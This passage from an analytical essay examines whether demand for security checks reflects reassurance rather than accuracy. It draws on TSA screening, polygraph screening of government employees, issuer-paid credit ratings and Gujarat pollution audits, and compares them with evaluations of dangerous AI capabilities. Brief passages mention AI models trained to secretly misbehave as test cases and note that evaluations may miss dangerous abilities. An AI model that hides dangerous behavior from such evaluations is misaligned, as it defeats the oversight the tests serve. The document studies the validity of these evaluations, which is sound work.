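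The inspector general's office then tested the checkpoints again. A 2026 letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth, published by Capitol Releases, cites reports that some body scanners "can't scan shoes" and that the new policy had created a vulnerability. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Five months after the final report, the inspector general had not received the formal response that the law requires within 90 days. Noem had told Congress that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general had seen no evidence of this.

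The shoes-on policy was still in place in November 2026, when Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, defended it at a House hearing and said it had never put travelers at risk (Stepheny Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*).

This episode only partly fits the hypothesis. An unwelcome test result did not change the decision, and secrecy protected passengers' confidence, though officials also have a legitimate reason to hide a weakness from attackers. But passengers hated the shoe rule. If they had valued it as reassurance, ending it would have been unpopular. By 2025 they seem to have wanted convenience more than a visible precaution.

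The finding also makes it harder to say which measures are theater. Schneier still counts shoe removal among the rules that make nobody safer. If the scanners cannot detect what is inside shoes, the rule may have covered a gap in screening, although how much that matters depends on whether anyone would try to exploit it.

### The case for theater

Schneier himself has defended some security theater. In a hospital where he was visiting friends with a new baby, every newborn wore an electronic ankle bracelet that set off an alarm if someone carried the baby out of the ward. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) calculates that the risk was tiny. The United States had about 233 abductions in 22 years, with some four million births a year, or one abduction for every 375,000 babies. By comparison, one baby in 145 died in infancy. Schneier concluded that the bracelets were mainly there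 to help mothers relax while doctors took their babies away for tests, and that this was a good enough reason to have them.

He makes the same argument about the National Guard troops who stood in airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They added almost nothing to security, but they reassured people who were too frightened to fly. The bracelets also protect hospitals legally. If someone abducted a baby, a jury might not forgive a hospital that had decided, correctly, that bracelets weren't worth the money.

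The legal scholar Amitai Aviram has a general theory of such cases, which he calls the placebo effect of law. A law can change how dangerous people think something is, whether or not it changes the danger itself. When people overestimate a risk, they waste money and effort avoiding it, and a law that calms them can prevent the waste. The politicians who pass it get the credit. Aviram calls this "bias arbitrage," comparing the politicians to traders who profit from a difference in price between two markets, as the University of Illinois News Bureau explains. Politicians compete with insurers, who can also profit from exaggerated fears, and with the media, which can profit from either spreading or debunking them. *Punishment as Placebo* (2025) extends the idea to criminal punishment and discusses whether harsh policies that fail to reduce crime might still have some value if they make people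 feel better about it.

The theory's weak point is that politicians get credit for calming people whether or not the fear was exaggerated, so they have no particular reason to stop once people's fear matches the risk.

### Travelers who drove instead

After September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although flying is much safer. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimates that the switch caused 327 additional road deaths a month in late 2001, after allowing for weather, road conditions and existing trends. The effect faded, but it may have caused about 2,300 deaths in total. Guards carrying unloaded rifles therefore saved lives if they persuaded even a few percent of those drivers to fly.

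It is unclear whether visible security did persuade people. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, an earlier study by the same economists (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007), used differences in when airports introduced new measures during 2002 to estimate their effect on air travel. When an airport began screening all checked bags, the number of passengers starting their trips there fell by about 6%, and by 9% at the 50 busiest airports. The number of connecting passengers on the same flights, who did not have to go through the screening, did not fall. The drop was larger on short trips, where driving is a realistic alternative.

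In surveys from those years, travelers said the new security made them feel safer, but their behavior suggests that the extra trouble mattered more to them. The 2007 study roughly estimates that this trouble caused more than 100 road deaths by leading people to drive instead of fly. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes a much higher estimate of 500 or more a year from the delays and costs of airport security in general. Passenger numbers hardly changed when government employees replaced private screeners at the checkpoints, though this change was at least as visible.

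This evidence does not refute Schneier's point about the troops. They appeared when fear was highest and did not make passengers unpack their bags, while many airports did not start screening all checked bags until the end of 2002, more than a year after the attacks. The evidence does suggest that security theater needs to avoid inconveniencing the people it is meant to reassure. A few airports avoided delaying passengers by building the baggage-screening machines into the conveyor system, out of sight. But passengers who never see the machines may not feel any safer because of them.

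Visible security might make people more afraid. A Cato Institute commentary argues that elaborate checks calm people just after an attack but later remind them of the danger. People who have put up with years of searches may also prefer to believe the searches were necessary, in which case screening creates some of the demand for more screening.

### When reassurance helps and when it harms

Reassurance helps when people are more afraid than the risk justifies, as long as it doesn't cost too much or make them too calm. The hospital bracelets meet this condition. Reassurance does harm when people are less afraid than they should be, because it relaxes them further. It can also do harm when the fear is exaggerated, if people give up precautions that work. A nurse who trusts the bracelets might watch the door less carefully, and an airline passenger who is sure that nobody could bring a bomb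 aboard might ignore a man holding a match to his shoe.

To know which condition applies, someone has to know the real risk. Schneier could defend the bracelets because there were 22 years of figures on hospital abductions. Nobody has such figures for catastrophic harm from AI, so nobody can show that a reassuring but inaccurate evaluation is correcting an exaggerated fear. Besides calming people, a pass on such an evaluation can lead a developer to release a model with weaker safeguards, giving up a real precaution because of a test that may have missed the danger.

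### Screening as a deterrent

Defenders of screening object that covert tests do not measure deterrence. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, made this argument to Rahmanan. An attacker who expects to be searched may never come to the airport. Hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government introduced universal screening that January. Screening does not explain the whole decline, as Rahmanan notes, but the equipment was primitive, so if screening helped at all, deterrence was probably part of the reason.

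In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, Schneier (2015) repeats his long-held view that screening doesn't have to catch every gun or bomb, because being caught with one has serious consequences. He still thought the 2015 result was bad. At that rate, a single attacker would have had a 96% chance of getting a weapon through. If screeners caught each person independently, a team of four armed attackers would have had a 16% chance of losing at least one member at the checkpoint, and a team of 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, would have had a 56% chance. Even very poor screening might therefore discourage a large conspiracy while doing little about a lone bomber.

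Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. If they had stayed away because they thought screening was good, the 2015 leak should have encouraged them, yet no attack on the scale of September 11 followed. Perhaps the cockpit doors or even a small risk of capture is enough to deter them, or perhaps very few people want to attack airliners. The absence of attacks is consistent with all of these explanations, and also with screening that provides no security.

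To separate deterrence from theater, researchers would need to count attempts, including failed and abandoned ones, and compare airports that adopted a measure early with those that adopted it late. This could work for a crime as common as hijacking was in 1972, but bombing attempts are now too rare. Captured plotters could say whether a rule had made them change their plans. Researchers would also have to count attacks on trains, crowds and other targets, since a bomber who gives up on airports may go somewhere else. The TSA usually cites the thousands of prohibited items that its officers find each year, but this does not show that screening deters attacks, because most passengers found with a knife were not planning one.

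Agencies that screen employees with lie detectors also defend the practice as a deterrent. Deterrence is a much weaker argument for AI evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Screening can persuade a would-be hijacker not to try, but a model that can write malware has that ability whether or not anyone tests for it. A test might still deter a developer from neglecting safeguards if the developer expected the test to expose the neglect and expected to lose something as a result.

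## Lie detector screening of government employees

The US government commissioned a scientific review of its lie detector test, and in 2003 the reviewers publicly concluded that the test was not accurate enough for screening employees. By contrast, the public knows how badly airport screeners did in covert tests mainly because officials leaked the results. After the lie detector review, one agency eventually cut its testing by about 90%, but others kept testing, and some tested more.

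### What a polygraph measures

A lie detector, or polygraph, records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares reactions to the important questions with those to comparison questions, and treats a stronger reaction to the important ones as a sign of lying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying. An honest person may sweat from anger, or from fear that the examiner won't believe them.

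After a theft, an examiner can ask a suspect, "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both know what a truthful answer would be. In screening, there is no known theft, so the examiner has to ask something general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. An employee who once mentioned a project to their spouse might calmly say no, while a colleague who did the same might panic.

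### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) draws on 57 studies of polygraph accuracy. Most used mock crimes, so the researchers knew who was lying. The council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents detect lies at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have not trained to beat them. It thought these studies overstated accuracy, partly because volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose. It found only one field study directly relevant to screening job applicants, and that study was flawed. It judged that screening was almost certainly less accurate than questioning about a known incident, and that trained spies might be able to fake the right reactions.

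To illustrate this, the council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than it believed any real polygraph to be. If one spy and one loyal employee took this test, the spy would have the more suspicious result nine times out of ten. Whoever runs the test still has to decide whether to fail people for fairly weak reactions (a "suspicious" cutoff) or only for strong ones (a "friendly" cutoff).

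| | Suspicious cutoff | Friendly cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,250 |

With the suspicious cutoff, a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (80% against 16%). But there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so about 200 innocent people fail for each spy who does. If examiners gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83% of those who failed would be guilty. In employee screening, a test that caught eight of the ten spies would have to fail no more than eight of the 9,990 loyal employees for spies to make up even half of those who failed.

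The friendly cutoff classifies 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. A pass also lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250.

Agencies seem to have preferred cutoffs that few people fail. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report in which only 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence tests (3%) produced a significant reaction or substantive information. After the FBI arrested its agent Robert Hanssen as a spy in 2001, it tested about 700 employees, and fewer than 1% had unresolved results. The FBI had never tested Hanssen, but the council thought that even if he had taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before anyone caught him.

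Demand for passing results would lead polygraph screening to miss guilty employees, but the agencies had another reason to avoid false alarms. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and had effectively suspended the officers involved, some of them for years, which badly damaged morale.

### What the agencies did after the review

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had commissioned the review, and Congress had ordered the department to take the findings into account. In April 2003 the department proposed keeping its screening program anyway. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham argued that this was compatible with the review because the department treated a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The council had recommended this approach for any agency that insisted on screening. But Abraham's argument dealt only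 with people who failed. Senator Jeff Bingaman objected that such an inaccurate test could create false confidence.

In September 2003, the department's deputy secretary told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of employees subject to screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The final rule, issued in 2006, went further by generally requiring a specific cause for a test, although it kept some random tests. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. The Congressional Research Service reports that this policy was still in force in February 2009.

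The department therefore did respond to evidence against its test, but only after criticism from the senators who oversaw it. Its employees were also unusual. Many of the laboratory scientists had opposed the polygraph from the start, and they were hard to replace, so a false alarm could make the department lose someone it badly needed.

Other agencies did the opposite. Eggen and Vedantam's *Polygraph Results Often in Question* (May 2006) reported that the CIA, the FBI and others were using polygraphs "more than ever." The FBI was running about 8,000 tests a year, and about a quarter of its applicants failed, far above the rate of unresolved results among its existing employees after Hanssen's arrest. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but wrongly rejecting an applicant also harms an agency less than losing a trained agent. Secrecy News' *Pentagon Use of Polygraph Tests Rises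 Sharply* (2012) describes a study that found the Defense Department had more than doubled its testing over a decade, to over 43,000 tests in a year, most of them for screening. That decade began before the review, but the review clearly didn't stop the growth.

Polygraphs remained central to security clearances in 2025, according to a CIA veteran's article, Defense One's *The Trump administration's lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help* (2025). Officials were also increasingly using them to look for people who talked to the press. In February 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ordered her department's examiners to ask about unauthorized contact with the media and nonprofits in every polygraph, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks* (2025). The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker notes that the heads of national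 intelligence, the Pentagon and the FBI also announced polygraphs to find leakers. FBI examiners reportedly asked one senior employee about criticism of the bureau's director, Kash Patel, according to Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*. Patel told the Senate in May 2026 that he had not ordered polygraph tests, but people familiar with recent ones told the New York Times that he had.

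In September 2026, the Pentagon was reportedly making about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff take polygraphs to find out who had leaked information about munitions stockpiles. The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026) describes testing on this scale as rare in leak investigations, while routine screening for clearances continued.

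The polygraph is better suited to investigating a leak than to general screening, because the examiner can ask about a particular event and the culprit may well be in the group. But if one of the 50 had leaked the information, the council's hypothetical test with its suspicious cutoff would have an 80% chance of failing the leaker and would also fail about eight innocent people on average.

Demand for polygraph screening thus persisted despite public evidence that the test was too inaccurate for the job. Such persistence is the kind of evidence that would best support the reassurance hypothesis. However, the agencies had no better lie detector to buy, since the council found that no alternative had outperformed the polygraph. Many officials also valued the test for reasons largely unrelated to detecting lies.

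### Admissions and deterrence

Some defenders dispute that the test is inaccurate. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy rates of 80% to 98%, although most of them concerned specific events. Its president compared polygraphs to mammograms, which are imperfect but useful. The council had considered the medical comparison and found that doctors screening for a rare disease either have a much more accurate test than the polygraph or can follow a positive result with a better one, whereas no such follow-up test exists for lying.

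Other defenders say that the machine gets people to talk. Alan Zelicoff, who left Sandia National Laboratories because he considered polygraphs unethical, described the method to Eggen and Vedantam. After two or three questions, the examiner looks hard at the chart, sighs and mentions a strange reading on the question about classified information. The examiner then offers to turn off the machine so that the employee can disclose whatever is troubling them. A 1983 congressional study found that National Security Agency officials who decided on clearances cared more about such admissions than about the test results.

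A polygraph can prompt admissions even if its reading means nothing. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a "bogus pipeline," an inert machine that they believe is a polygraph. Admissions can still be useful information, and an agency that keeps the polygraph to get them wants more than reassurance. But people often admit to fairly minor things, such as the undeclared relationships and decades-old casual drug use mentioned by Defense One. These confessions may be poor evidence of whether the test would expose a spy, and the council found that agencies were inconsistent about whether they were trying to get admissions or expose spies.

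The polygraph may also deter people from spying, or from applying for a sensitive job if they have something to hide. The council thought this likely but was struck by how little evidence there was. The Energy Department used deterrence to justify keeping random tests, which probably deter people better than tests they know about in advance.

Deterrence, like admissions, depends on people's beliefs about the test rather than on its accuracy. The council expected evidence against the polygraph to eventually weaken both benefits. That may take a long time, since many people know the polygraph mainly from television dramas in which it works. It probably deters professional spies least, because they can read the research and practice countermeasures.

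The council also listed greater public confidence in national security organizations as a possible benefit of screening. This is the only benefit on its list that is purely reassurance.

### Trusting people who pass

The council worried most that security officials would believe in the test too. After meeting officials from several agencies, it concluded that many of them regarded anyone who passed a polygraph as "cleared" of suspicion. They might then put off the next background investigation or ignore a colleague's odd behavior. A pass under a friendly cutoff reveals little, so relaxing in these ways could leave an agency less safe than if it had never used the test.

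An agency needs employees to believe that the lie detector works, or the test won't deter them or lead them to confess. The same belief is dangerous among its security officials, who need to remain skeptical. But those officials are also employees who take the same tests, so the agency can't easily get the benefits of the belief without the danger.

Officials do not always act on bad results. The CIA let Aldrich Ames, who was spying for Moscow, keep working despite questionable polygraph results. Examiners may also be reluctant to fail powerful people. William Iacono, a psychologist who studies the technique, told Eggen and Vedantam that tests rarely find problems among senior staff, while 30% to 40% of applicants for entry-level jobs fail. He suggested that failing the director of the CIA would hurt an examiner's career.

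Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), three House Democrats, wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem about a Politico report that the acting head of the government's cybersecurity agency had failed a polygraph. Six career employees involved in arranging the test had lost their access to classified information. The stated reason was that they had given the acting head false information about whether the test was required. Whether or not that was true, the episode could make other employees reluctant to arrange a polygraph for a superior.

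### How AI evaluation differs

The council could judge the polygraph because researchers had tested it on people they knew to be lying or telling the truth. Evaluators have no comparable set of AI models known to have caused a catastrophe. They can train a model to secretly misbehave and see whether a test detects it, but this is much like the mock crimes in polygraph studies and may reveal as little about real cases. It is therefore much harder to show that a test for catastrophic AI harm has poor validity, and a developer can more reasonably claim not to know that it does.

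Agencies that screened employees with polygraphs could not know about every spy they had missed, but they could have kept records of their tests and compared them with what later investigations found. The National Research Council reports that none of them collected data in a form that anyone could use to assess the test's accuracy. It also found no serious government effort to develop the science of lie detection, despite decades of criticism. Keeping good records would have cost little compared with giving tens of thousands of tests a year. This neglect fits the reassurance hypothesis better than continued use of the polygraph does, although agencies that mainly wanted admissions also had little reason to measure accuracy.

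AI evaluators have fewer cases to check than a security agency does. An agency can't thoroughly investigate 1,600 employees, but if developers released 30 major models a year, a test that wrongly flagged 16% of safe ones would flag about five. Evaluators could follow up with slower and better tests, such as laboratory trials with beginners. They can therefore use a strict cutoff more easily than a security agency can, though each false alarm might delay a product and give its developer a reason to want a more lenient cutoff.

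## Credit ratings and pollution audits: who pays for the certificate

Security agencies pay for their own polygraph tests, but in many other markets the company under inspection picks and pays the inspector, which gives the inspector a reason to be lenient. Banks paid for the credit ratings on the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid for their own pollution audits. Both the ratings and the audits turned out to be badly wrong, mostly in the customer's favor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat that changed how auditors were hired and paid for about half of the factories and measured the effect on accuracy.

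### Why buyers also wanted high grades

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the top grade is AAA, or triple-A. Before 2008, three agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) dominated the business, and much of their growth came from rating securities built out of home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell the pool in slices called tranches. Investors in the lowest tranches took the first losses, so the top tranches could be much safer than the underlying loans. The agencies typically rated 80% to 95% of a deal triple-A, even when the loans had gone to people with poor credit records (subprime loans).

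The issuer, the bank selling the securities, paid for the rating. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) explain in *The Credit Ratings Game* that an agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating, and that an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The agencies could not easily risk displeasing an arranger, because just 12 arrangers brought in 80% of the business in one sample of subprime deals. Senator Carl Levin said in a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three agencies had doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex products.

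That explains why the agencies might have been lenient, but not why investors accepted it, since they would lose money if a rating was too generous. One reason is that many investors gained from a high grade whether or not it was accurate, because regulators had written ratings into their rules. Some investors could only buy securities with good ratings, and banks needed less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to hold highly rated securities.

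Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank needs $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary assets but only $1.60 for every $100 of triple-A securities. With $8 of capital, it can hold either $100 of ordinary assets or $500 of triple-A securities. If each earns half a percent more than the bank pays to borrow, the ordinary assets yield a profit of 50 cents a year and the securities $2.50. The bank earns the extra $2 because of the grade, and would earn it even if the grade contained no information about risk, at least until the losses arrived.

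This reassurance is proof of compliance, and the regulators created the demand for it. They also limited who could supply it. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognized agencies. It began with seven firms, mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC admitted no new firm until 2003. *Ratings Reform* (2014), a law review article, describes a view that follows from this history. On that view, the agencies were less sellers of information than holders of a licensing power, which regulators had unwisely given them and which they used for their own benefit.

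### Shopping among honest agencies

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. Payment by the issuer therefore doesn't easily explain why the damage took 30 years to appear. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp think the trigger was complexity. In their model, every agency is honest and unbiased, but the issuer collects several ratings and publishes only the best one, and investors fail to allow for this. The practice, called ratings shopping, does little harm when an asset is simple, because the agencies agree about it. When an asset is hard to value, their estimates differ more, so the issuer has a wider range to choose from.

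Take a security with a true default risk of 10%. Two agencies each estimate the risk as 5%, 10% or 15%, with equal chance and independently of each other. Each is right on average. The issuer publishes whichever estimate is lower:

| | Agency B estimates 5% | Agency B estimates 10% | Agency B estimates 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A estimates 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Agency A estimates 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
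| Agency A estimates 15% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

The nine outcomes are equally likely. Investors see 5% in five of them, 10% in three and 15% in one, so the average published risk is 70 ÷ 9, or about 7.8%. With a third agency, it would fall to about 6.7%. If the asset were simpler and the estimates were 9%, 10% or 11%, two agencies would give an average of about 9.6%, which hardly anyone would distinguish from 10%.

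An investigator who checked either agency's files would find nothing wrong, because that agency's estimates average 10%. The bias arises when the issuer discards the other estimate. A buyer who knew about the shopping could correct for it by adding a couple of percentage points to the published estimate, and requiring the issuer to publish both estimates would remove the bias.

Issuers did shop for ratings. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, as saying that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." Securities made by repackaging mortgage bonds were also more likely to be downgraded later if only one agency had rated them, as one would expect if issuers had dropped a less favorable rating.

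### Agencies that inflate their ratings

Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption of honesty. In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, while the rest are bad and default with some probability. An agency receives a signal, usually correct, about whether an investment is good or bad. It then offers the issuer a report, and the issuer decides whether to pay for it. If an agency calls an investment good and it defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

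An agency that receives a bad signal can therefore tell the truth and probably lose the fee, or report the investment as good and hope. Lying pays when

fee > (chance that the signal is right) × (chance that a bad investment defaults) × (cost to the agency's reputation).

Say the fee is $1 million, the signal is right 90% of the time, and bad investments default 20% of the time. Then 18% of lies are followed by a default, and the agency will lie unless a default would cost it more than about $5.6 million in future business. During a boom, when house prices are rising and even bad borrowers can refinance, perhaps only 5% of bad investments default. Then only 4.5% of lies are followed by a default, and a default would have to cost the agency more than about $22 million to stop it from lying. These figures are invented, but the inequality follows from the model. Bolton and colleagues cite research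 which found that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the real estate boom.

This model's key assumption is that some investors are "trusting" and take ratings at face value, while the rest recognize inflated ratings and pay only what a security is worth. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer can gain from an inflated rating, and the more it will pay for one. Investors may be trusting because they have little incentive to check. One example in the paper is a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out, and who therefore gains little from the hard work of checking a complicated security. Rules that tell managers to buy only highly rated securities have the same effect.

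That is close to the reassurance hypothesis. The important difference is that the trusting investors in the model have not worked out that the test is poor, while the hypothesis allows for buyers who would not care if they learned this.

More competition does not solve the problem, and may make it worse. The issuer pays for the rating, so a rival agency does not necessarily win customers by being more accurate. Bolton and colleagues find that investors are often better off with a single agency, even though two ratings could tell them more, because a second agency gives the issuer an alternative. They point to a study of corporate bonds in which ratings got worse as Fitch became a stronger competitor to the two larger agencies. The timing could have other causes, but if buyers had rewarded accuracy, competition should have improved the ratings.

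### Ratings that nobody has to believe

In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris model a market in which investors understand ratings perfectly well. Ratings give investors information and also determine how regulators treat the securities they hold. When rules favor highly rated securities, the number of such securities always rises, but ratings may become either more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by giving up on research and selling high grades, because investors will pay for the grade itself.

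Of the three models, this one is closest to the pure reassurance hypothesis, because demand for the certificate survives even though everyone knows it contains little information. The model also implies that a regulator who wants better tests could get worse ones by increasing the reward for a pass, since past some point a larger reward gives everyone a reason to stop looking closely.

The models can all be true at once, and the crisis is not a clean test of them. In each model, poor ratings can persist even though someone knows how to produce better ones.

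### How the top-rated securities fared

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used Moody's as its case study. Moody's eventually downgraded about 80% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. For comparison, only six private companies in the United States held a triple-A rating in early 2010. Across a wider set of securities, *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counts 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from triple-A.

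The losses were smaller than these figures suggest, because a downgraded security does not necessarily default. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed, until December 2013, mortgage securities issued without government backing. *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their paper, puts the total losses at less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes their finding that triple-A subprime securities had lost 0.42% on average, compared with 2.2% for triple-A securities made from prime mortgages (loans to borrowers with good credit).

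This is serious evidence against the usual account. As forecasts of whether investors would get their money back, the notorious subprime ratings were better than ratings that drew little criticism. Ospina and Uhlig concede that even 0.42% may be a large loss for securities of this grade. Their average also covers the whole market, including securities from before the worst years of lending, so it is weaker evidence about those from 2006. It also excludes collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which banks created by repackaging mortgage securities and obtaining new ratings. On average, about 70% of the assets in one common type of CDO were mortgage-related bonds, and most of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. These assets failed together when house prices fell everywhere.

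Investors also used the grades for more than forecasting losses over seven years. They borrowed against triple-A securities, counted them as safe when calculating their capital, and expected to be able to sell them at any time. A bank that had to sell in late 2008 could not hold the securities until 2013, when it would have been clear that the loss was small. The inquiry commission concluded that the downgrades themselves "wreaked havoc across markets and firms."

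### Honest mistakes and convenient ones

The rating agencies probably made some of their errors in good faith. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, told Congress in 2008 that the agency's historical data and assumptions had "significantly underestimated the severity" of what followed. The data came from years when house prices mostly rose, and they contained few loans of the new, riskier kinds. Nobody could have checked the new ratings against a nationwide crash that had not happened yet, and people who test AI models for catastrophic abilities have the same problem.

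But some evidence suggests that the agencies could have done better with what they had. Bolton and colleagues describe research by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, who found that the agencies often adjusted the output of their risk models before settling on a rating. The adjustments tended to raise the rating, whereas random errors would have gone both ways. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that, at one agency, the team that monitored existing CDO ratings made more accurate judgments than the team that worked with paying customers. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Another study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

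Cost is not a good excuse for the breakdown at Moody's either, because the agency could have hired more analysts and chose not to. The commission lists a lack of resources among the causes, but adds that Moody's was making record profits. Its operating margin had been above 50% for six years.

What investors knew is harder to establish. The commission says they relied on ratings "often blindly," and that major financial institutions bought securities they "did not care to examine." Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that owning billions of dollars of top-rated mortgage bonds would "not in any way have excited my attention." A top rating had the same effect on him as a passed polygraph had on security officials.

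This case supports the reassurance hypothesis but also poses a problem for it. The hypothesis holds that people should care about accuracy when they bear the losses, and these banks bore enormous losses. One possible explanation is that the employees who bought the securities were spending other people's money and collecting bonuses every year. The commission thought that everyone in the chain expected to pass the risk on before anything went wrong. Alternatively, the buyers may have believed the ratings because ratings had usually been right. Trusting a certificate with a good record is a reasonable way to save time, and it becomes a demand for reassurance only if buyers keep trusting the certificate despite evidence that its record has changed.

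Investors and regulators kept using the ratings even after critics raised the conflict of interest, following the East Asian financial crisis of 1997 and again following the collapses of Enron in 2001 and WorldCom in 2002. But like users of the polygraph, they had few alternatives, because the rules referred to the ratings and the SEC had kept most competitors out.

In 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront, whatever the rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the reason to inflate a rating but leaves issuers free to shop, so they would also make agencies disclose every rating an issuer requests. But an agency that is paid regardless has less reason to work carefully, so someone has to check its methods. Nobody ran an experiment to test such a package on Wall Street.

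### Pollution audits that everyone distrusted

Gujarat is one of India's most industrial and most polluted states. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure what came out of the pipes and chimneys, and send a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

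On paper, the system had good safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to get a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

According to Duflo and colleagues, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and people in the business said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

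The audits had gone on like this for 13 years. They are one of the clearest examples of a certificate that persisted after people had stopped believing it was accurate. Plants bought the audits because the penalty for not submitting one was closure and the loss of water and electricity, not because they found the audits reassuring. Industry representatives had sued, without success, to end the requirement, complaining that the board never followed up on the reports. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review.

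### Changing the auditors' incentives

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to study 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old rules. The new rules had four parts.

The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, not from the plant. Engineers from independent technical colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000,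 which kept the average at 45,000.

The repeat visits, which the study calls backchecks, gave auditors a reason not to invent results and let the researchers check the audits' accuracy. If visits were chosen for backchecks independently, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have had an 89% chance that the engineers followed up at least one of them. The colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves, so they had no customers to please. At the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so that they had a second reading to compare with the audits in each group.

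| Final audit season of 2010 | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit when engineers repeated them | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit when repeated | 19% | 14% |

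The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, 44.3% of the repeated readings broke the limit, and the auditors hid violations equal to at least 28.8% of all readings, so the audits' sensitivity, the share of violations they caught, was roughly 35% at most. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives at most 86%. Both figures are upper limits because any clean readings that auditors wrongly reported as violations would make the number of hidden violations look smaller.

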